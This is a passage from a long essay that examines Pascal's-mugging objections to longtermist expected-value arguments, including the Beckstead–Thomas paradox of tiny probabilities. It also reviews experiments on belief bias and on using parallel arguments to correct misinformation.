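The parody about super x-risks is weaker because Masrani does not name one. A longtermist can reply that a risk someone has just invented is less probable than an asteroid impact, since we know that asteroids exist. But Greaves and MacAskill's method does favour the largest possibilities. The biggest scenario they list, in which digital minds fill the Milky Way, contains 10^45 lives. Someone who gave it a one-in-a-billion chance would expect at least 10^36 future people. A project that slightly raised the chance of this scenario could then be worth more than one that prevented extinction but kept humanity on Earth.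 Some longtermists would accept that conclusion and see Masrani's parody as raising a question about priorities rather than refuting their view.

Masrani's more radical objection is that the expected size of the future is undefined. He says there are infinitely many possible futures, because someone might shout "1", or "2", or any other number. We can't find the proportion of futures in which humanity dies out, because in an infinite collection the proportion depends on the order in which we count them.

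This objection applies equally to bednets. There are infinitely many possible futures in which someone distributes bednets, and people might shout any number in those too. If the objection were sound, we could not estimate how many lives bednets will save, but Masrani relies on that estimate. We can assign probabilities to infinitely many possibilities without counting them. For example, if someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, there is no limit to how many tosses this may take, but the expected number is two. Masrani is right that the probabilities have to be based on something, and for bednets they are based on trials.

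A more useful way to challenge the numbers is to ask what happens after we prevent a catastrophe. Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, describes the philosopher David Thorstad's argument that longtermists expect far too many future people, partly because they neglect this question. Even if we prevent one catastrophe, a later one could still cause extinction. If the risk of extinction were 10% in every century, humanity would last about ten more centuries on average, or 10^11 lives at ten billion per century. Using Greaves and MacAskill's other figures, $100 of AI safety work would then save 0.1 lives, which is four times as many as bednets would save, rather than 40 trillion times as many.

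A longtermist can answer that the risk may fall once humanity has dealt with its most dangerous technologies. Even a 1% chance that it would fall to almost nothing and that humanity would survive for a million years would alone add 10^12 lives. But the result again depends on a large number multiplied by a probability that nobody has measured.

### Mistaking a large payoff for the fault

Many people reject arguments of this kind as just Pascal's Wager. Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, argues that this is often a mistake. He had remarked that our physics may be wrong and that humanity might survive forever. If so, losing that infinite future would be worse than any other mistake we could make. Someone asked whether this was a form of Pascal's Wager.

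Yudkowsky had often heard the same question about cryonics, which means freezing people who have just died in the hope that future doctors will revive them. A supporter says that it could give you a thousand more years of life, and a critic mentions Pascal. Yudkowsky answers that the Wager fails because its probability is tiny and rival gods offer opposite rewards, not because its reward is large. He thinks critics see the large payoff of cryonics and assume, without checking, that the probability must be tiny too. He thinks cryonics has a substantial chance of working, regardless of the payoff.

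One commenter thought Yudkowsky had misread the critics, and accused him of a "Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy Fallacy". In his example, the supporter of cryonics mentions a large payoff but gives no probability, ignores possible harms, and doesn't consider whether the thousandth extra year of life would be worth as much as the first. Asking whether this is Pascal's Wager is a fair way to ask for what is missing. The commenter agreed that it would be wrong to say "that is just Pascal's Wager" and stop listening.

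Both points seem right. A critic can use the comparison to ask whether a premise carries over to longtermism, but a critic who uses it to dismiss longtermism is assuming that the premise does. Greaves and MacAskill have answered the question by giving probabilities, so a critic of their paper now has to dispute those probabilities or how the paper uses them.

Defenders of work on AI risk say that the probability of a catastrophe is not tiny. The estimates that Greaves and MacAskill cite range from 1% to 10%, far above Pascal's one in ten quadrillion. But a donor needs to know the probability that the donation will prevent a catastrophe. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, that is one in 100,000 for $1 billion and one in ten billion for $10,000.

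They don't think it is fanatical for a society to act on a chance of one in 100,000. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it is strange to wear a helmet. They are less sure about individuals, because few everyday decisions depend on a chance of one in ten billion.

The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Pascal's mugging* mentions the reply that the reasons to support such causes resemble ordinary reasons to vote. One vote is very unlikely to decide an election, but millions of votes together always do. Similarly, if a million people each gave $10,000 to AI safety and every dollar were equally effective, they would reduce the risk by one in 10,000. By contrast, if a million people each met a different mugger, and each mugger had Pascal's one in ten quadrillion chance of telling the truth, the chance that at least one of those people would be paid would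 still be about one in ten billion. This difference matters to anyone who thinks of a donation as a share in a joint effort, but it doesn't affect the expected value of a single donation, which is the same whether or not other people give.

### The devil's tickets

A critic could accept that the probabilities differ and still reject the rule that both arguments rely on. Pascal's mugger shows that maximising expected value can have absurd results, so perhaps we should replace it with a rule that ignores very small chances of very large rewards. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every alternative has its own counterintuitive results.

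"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" begins with a thought experiment in which you are about to die and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years but has a 99.9% chance of working. This looks like an excellent trade, so you accept. He next offers 100 years with a probability of 99.9% × 99.9%, or about 99.8%. Each new ticket gives you ten times as many years and is 0.1% less likely to work than the last. After 50,000 trades, your ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10^21, so you will almost certainly die that night.

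Every trade seemed wise, but the result is a disaster. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any rule for comparing such gambles must have at least one of these properties:

- It is reckless. It tells you to give up any certain benefit, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one.
- It is timid. At some point, it allows you to refuse any increase in the reward, however large, to avoid a tiny fall in its probability.
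- It is non-transitive. It can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

The proof has the same steps as the devil's trades. If a rule is not timid, then for every ticket there is a better one that is slightly less likely to work. Repeated trades can reduce the probability to any level above zero. If the rule is also transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first, which makes the rule reckless.

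In *Summary*, a plain-language account of the paper, Francis gives everyday examples of both extremes. It would be too timid to stay at home without toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops. It would be reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party you can afford only if you win the lottery.

Maximising expected value is reckless if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be. Each of the devil's trades multiplies the expected number of happy years by 9.99, so someone who maximises that number accepts all of them. According to Beckstead and Thomas, someone who follows a reckless rule also prefers the smallest chance of an infinite reward to any guaranteed finite one, which brings back Pascal's original Wager. A longtermist who follows such a rule and thinks, as Yudkowsky does, that an infinite future is possible therefore cannot avoid the Wager's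 first fault by pointing out that 10^24 is finite.

On the most natural timid view, value has an upper limit, so each further happy life adds less as the total approaches it. How much it matters to save humanity then depends on how many happy lives there are elsewhere. Before choosing between a safe way to save a few people and a risky way to save many, you might need to know how many happy aliens live in a galaxy you can never reach. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, calls this an argument from "strange dependence on space and time". Beckstead and Thomas add that timid rules tend to require extreme caution in some cases and still recommend long shots in others.

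Another timid rule is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. If the threshold is one in a million, a government should spend $1 billion to reduce the risk from AI by one in 100,000. But if 100,000 donors could each give $10,000 to raise the same sum, each should ignore the cause, because one donation reduces the risk by only one in ten billion. Greaves and MacAskill roughly estimate that wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive reduces the risk of death by about one in a billion. The rule would therefore give a driver no reason to wear one on any such trip, even though these reductions add up over a lifetime of short trips.

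Petra Kosonen argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, according to a summary of the paper, that ignoring small probabilities protects us from Pascal's mugger but need not undermine the case for longtermism.

The remaining option is to accept each trade but deny that the last ticket is better than the first. Someone with these preferences would pay the devil a little for each trade and then pay him again to get the first ticket back, like the person who pays to swap fruit in a circle.

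### What the mugger can still show

"Pascal should hand over his wallet" seems obviously false, and most people would infer that the rule that implies it is wrong. The paradox weakens that inference, because any rule that lets Pascal keep his wallet, however much the mugger promises, has to be timid or non-transitive, and its results can seem just as wrong. Since at least one of the three options must be correct, at least one conclusion that looks absurd is true. The absurdity of paying the mugger therefore counts against maximising expected value, but we have to compare it with the problems of the alternatives.

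Greaves and MacAskill consider a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but it will almost certainly save nobody. They accept that it seems at least permissible to save the thousand, and regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail. However, they tentatively conclude in favour of their argument, because they think that our intuitions about very small probabilities are unreliable and that avoiding such gambles may require giving up too much.

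The paradox does not show that Pascal should pay. MacAskill has said that it seems very intuitive to refuse such long shots, and that proving there is a paradox doesn't mean we should pursue them. If a map makes Greenland look as big as Africa, that is a good reason not to measure Greenland on it, even though every flat map of the world distorts something. Similarly, the mugger case is a reason not to trust expected value when the probability is minute and the reward is enormous, even if we have no better rule for such cases.

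How much this damages longtermism depends on which version someone defends. If the case for AI safety relies on 10^24 future people and would still hold if the chance of success were one in a quintillion, it uses expected value in the kind of case where the mugger makes it doubtful. A longtermist who assumes 10^14 people and a society that can reduce the risk by one in 100,000 is much less vulnerable to the mugger objection, because even many timid rules would give that chance significant weight. But the smaller population leaves less room for error. On those figures $100 saves 100 lives, so the case fails if AI safety work is 4,000 times less effective than Greaves and MacAskill assume, and nobody has measured how effective it is.

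## Experiments on how people judge absurd and parallel arguments

Most people reject the mugger's conclusion before finding anything wrong with his reasoning. A critic who uses a parody hopes this reaction will lead people to a flaw in the target argument, but people may only dislike the conclusion and learn nothing about the argument. Psychologists have studied a related tendency, called belief bias, to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic.

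### Syllogisms about cigarettes

*On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) reports the standard experiment. It used syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises about three categories, like the one about procrastinators. Some were valid and some invalid, and each kind included both believable and unbelievable conclusions. The table gives a slightly reworded example of each combination.

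| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. Therefore, some cigarettes are not addictive. |
| Invalid | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. Therefore, some cigarettes are not addictive. |

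The two arguments in each row are parallel because they have the same form, with "cigarettes" and "addictive things" swapped. The arguments in the bottom row are invalid, even though one has a true conclusion. If the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, and some other cigarettes were cheap and not addictive, the bottom-left argument would have true premises and a false conclusion.

In the first experiment, 24 students judged one argument of each kind. Each argument was on a different topic and appeared in a short passage like a newspaper article. The students had to assume the passage was true and say whether the conclusion necessarily followed. Evans and colleagues then ran two more experiments with other students. The percentages below are for students who said the conclusion followed.

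| | 24 students | 64 students | 32 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the second experiment, some students saw the premises and the conclusion without the passage, and the bias was about the same. In the third, the instructions stressed twice that students should say yes only if the conclusion followed logically. About two-thirds still accepted the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

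These results give critics a reason to test an argument by applying it to a different subject. In the first experiment, almost everyone missed the invalid step when they believed the conclusion, but almost everyone rejected an argument of the same form when they did not believe its conclusion.

But the results are also a reason to distrust people's reactions to a parody. The students accepted the valid form 92% of the time when the conclusion was believable, but only 46% of the time when it was unbelievable. A critic could therefore give a valid argument a ridiculous conclusion and convince about half the audience that its logic was bad. Suppose that half of all parodies are valid and that people react to them as these students did. They would reject 92% of the invalid ones and 54% of the valid ones, so a parody that they rejected would have a 92/(92 + 54), or 63%, chance of being invalid,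 only slightly above the initial 50%.

Outside the laboratory, people don't have to assume that the premises are true. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise, as the argument about trout did, so people who dismiss such an argument are right to think it is flawed. They are mistaken if they blame its logic and then reject the target argument for having the same logic.

In *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, Cruz, Hayes and colleagues question the sharp contrast between logic and belief for a related reason. Someone who is 90% sure of both premises of a valid two-premise argument should be at least 80% sure of its conclusion. If they find the conclusion absurd and give it a probability of 5%, they have to become less sure of the premises, but they can still accept that the argument is valid.

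### Starting from the conclusion

Evans and colleagues asked 48 of the students to think aloud as they worked. Some talked only about the conclusion, others began with the conclusion and then turned to the premises, and others began with the premises. When the argument was valid but its conclusion was unbelievable, students answered wrongly 70% of the time if they mentioned only the conclusion, 48% if they went from the conclusion to the premises, and 30% if they began with the premises.

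This suggests that a critic should ask people whether they accept the premises of a parody before telling them its conclusion. However, the students chose where to start, and those who started from the premises may have found the problem easier. The experiment did not test whether making people start from the premises would help.

The unbelievable conclusions were also only mildly unbelievable. Another 32 people rated the conclusions from 1 (completely unbelievable) to 7 (completely believable). The believable ones averaged about 6.1 and the unbelievable ones about 3.1, only about a point below the midpoint of 4. "AI is a fish" would surely score lower, so parodies might produce a stronger bias than Evans and colleagues measured.

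Later researchers found the same bias with other materials. In *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?*, people judged a short set of similar syllogisms. They were right 99% of the time when logic and belief agreed, but 55% of the time when they conflicted.

In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) wrote new syllogisms and again found that people tended to accept believable conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises. The language models in the study, such as GPT-3.5, had a similar bias. One example is the argument that all students read, some people who read also write essays, and therefore some students write essays. People often call this valid, but they are much less likely to do so if "write essays" becomes "are professors", even though both versions are invalid.

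In *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning*, Keller and colleagues (2023) extended this research to conclusions that people have political commitments about. Such commitments could also affect how people judge a parody. Two readers of Grace's argument about corporations might disagree about its logic because one already distrusts corporations.

### Better reasoning or more rejection

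In the first experiment by Evans and colleagues, students accepted valid arguments 38 percentage points more often than invalid ones when the conclusions were unbelievable, but equally often when the conclusions were believable. One explanation is that people accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree. If so, making the same argument about a different subject, where the conclusion is absurd, helps people see the flaw because they check the logic more carefully.

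In 2010, the psychologists Dube, Rotello and Heit argued that believing a conclusion affects how readily people call an argument valid, but not how well they can tell valid arguments from invalid ones. They used signal detection theory, which describes how people make decisions from uncertain impressions. In this model, a reader calls an argument valid if it seems stronger than some threshold. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but some invalid arguments seem stronger than some valid ones.

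For example, suppose the impressions follow two bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart. If the threshold is halfway between the averages, the reader accepts 69% of valid arguments and 31% of invalid ones. If a believable conclusion lowers the threshold by 1.5 standard deviations, the reader accepts 98% of valid arguments and 84% of invalid ones. The gap shrinks from 38 points to 14, although the reader's ability to tell valid from invalid arguments hasn't changed. On this account, an absurd conclusion raises the threshold, so people reject more valid arguments as well as more invalid ones.

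The results from 1983 don't fit this account perfectly, because students in the first experiment did not distinguish valid from invalid arguments at all when the conclusions were believable. But 22 of the 24 students (92%) accepted the valid argument, and if the other two had as well, the result would have been close to what the account predicts. Averaging over people with different thresholds can also create or hide differences in ability.

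Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, avoided this problem by reanalysing the individual answers of 993 people in 22 studies, who had rated how sure they were that each argument was valid or invalid. On a scale where zero means guessing, their ability to tell valid from invalid arguments was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones. These scores correspond to about 62% and 63% correct answers if the threshold for calling an argument valid is halfway between the averages for valid and invalid arguments. The analysis found substantial evidence that ability was practically the same for both kinds of conclusion. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, used a different model and also concluded that belief affects people's readiness to accept an argument.

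However, the average may hide differences between people. Trippas and colleagues looked more closely at 182 people who had also taken a three-question test of whether they think past a tempting wrong answer. One question says that 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days, and asks how long 5 workers would take to make 5 widgets. Many people answer 5 days, but the correct answer is 100 days, because each worker needs 100 days to make one widget.

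The 111 people who got at least one question right judged arguments with unbelievable conclusions more accurately than those with believable ones. They scored 1.38 and 0.91, which correspond to about 75% and 68% correct if the threshold is halfway between the averages. The 71 who got every question wrong scored 0.49 and 0.55, or about 60% and 61%. Trippas and colleagues call this pattern far from clear-cut, but according to *The neural correlates of belief bias*, earlier experiments had also found an effect on accuracy only when people of higher cognitive ability had unlimited time to judge complex syllogisms.

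An absurd conclusion may help some people find the flaw in an argument if they have time to think, while it makes others reject the argument without understanding it any better. This is awkward for critics who, like Scott Alexander, value parodies for their speed, because a listener who dismisses an argument within five seconds has probably not had time to benefit from the absurdity as careful reasoners seem to.

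### Parallel arguments against misinformation

In the experiments on belief bias, people judged each argument separately, so the experiments didn't test whether seeing a parallel argument changes people's minds about the first. Misinformation researchers have come closer to testing this by showing people a false claim with a correction and measuring how many still believe the claim.

John Cook, who draws cartoons about climate misinformation under the name Cranky Uncle, often uses parallel arguments as corrections. *Testing the Effectiveness of Correction Placement and Type on Instagram* (Vraga, Kim and colleagues, 2020), which he co-wrote, tested one on a national sample. The false claim was that emitting carbon dioxide is good because carbon dioxide is plant food. The fact-focused correction explained that plants also need suitable temperatures and a steady water supply. The logic-focused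 correction explained that the claim oversimplifies what plants need. A cartoon made the same point with a parallel argument about eating ice cream.

The researchers divided the participants into five groups. One saw only the false claim, and each of the others saw one of the two corrections either before or after the claim. In Cranky Uncle's *Which counters misinformation better*, Cook reports that the correction about logic reduced belief in the claim in either order. The factual correction worked equally well if it came after the claim, but had no effect if it came before. When a reader asked whether the study was large enough to show a difference, Cook answered that the differences were statistically significant, but that this was only one study and needed replication on other issues and fallacies.

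Some evidence already suggested that the results would vary by issue. In *Testing Logic-based and Humor-based Corrections for Science, Health, and Political Misinformation* (2019), Vraga, Kim and Cook had compared humorous corrections with plain logical ones for claims about climate change, gun control and vaccination against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. Both kinds of correction reduced false beliefs about the vaccine, but neither reduced those about climate change or gun control.

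Other evidence on humour is mixed. Tech4Humanity Lab (2023) reports that parallel arguments can work especially well with humour and entertaining cartoons, but that using real misinformation can offend participants. According to a review summarised by The Communication Initiative, the research is inconclusive. In one study from the review, a satirical message about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine made people with false beliefs about the vaccine less defensive. But the review also warns that satire can spread false beliefs.

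### Whether people notice an unfair parody

Even when these corrections work, it is hard to tell how much the parallel argument contributed. In the Instagram experiment, the same post explained the fallacy and illustrated it with ice cream, so the explanation alone might have worked just as well. To find out, researchers would have to compare a group that saw only the explanation with one that saw only the parallel.

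The studies also measured whether people still believed the claim, not whether they understood what was wrong with the argument for it. Someone could understand the flaw and still reasonably believe the claim, because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. Someone who gives up a false belief after seeing a cartoon is better off, but a cartoon might also lead people to give up a true belief by making it look silly. The researchers corrected only false claims, so their results can't show whether people would resist a parody of a good argument.

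The ice cream parallel is not quite fair. Daily Kos' *Are Facts Or Logic Better For Debunking Misinformation* quotes the correction as comparing the claim about plants to saying that ice cream is all we need to eat because humans need calcium. But the target argument says only that more carbon dioxide is good for plants, not that plants need nothing else. The matching conclusion would be that more ice cream is good for us, which is less absurd and might be true for someone short of calcium. The exaggeration makes the cartoon funnier, but it also makes the target argument look worse than it is, and the researchers did not ask whether anyone noticed the exaggeration.

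An experiment could test this by keeping the parody the same and varying whether it is fair. For example, participants could read Podhoretz's argument that marijuana leads to heroin, followed by Heidelberger's reply that heroin addicts also began by drinking water. Half would read about a town where 90% of people had smoked marijuana, which makes the comparison with water close. The others would read about a town where only 10% had, so the comparison leaves out the best evidence for the argument. A control group for each town would rate the argument without seeing the reply, because the figures alone should affect how strong the argument seems.

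If people can tell when a parody is unfair, the reply should lower their rating of the argument much more in the first town than in the second. If it lowers both ratings equally, they are reacting to the absurd conclusion about water. Researchers could test the halibut parody the same way by showing it to some people after the bare story about coffee and to others after the version that adds that most alarms turn out to be false.
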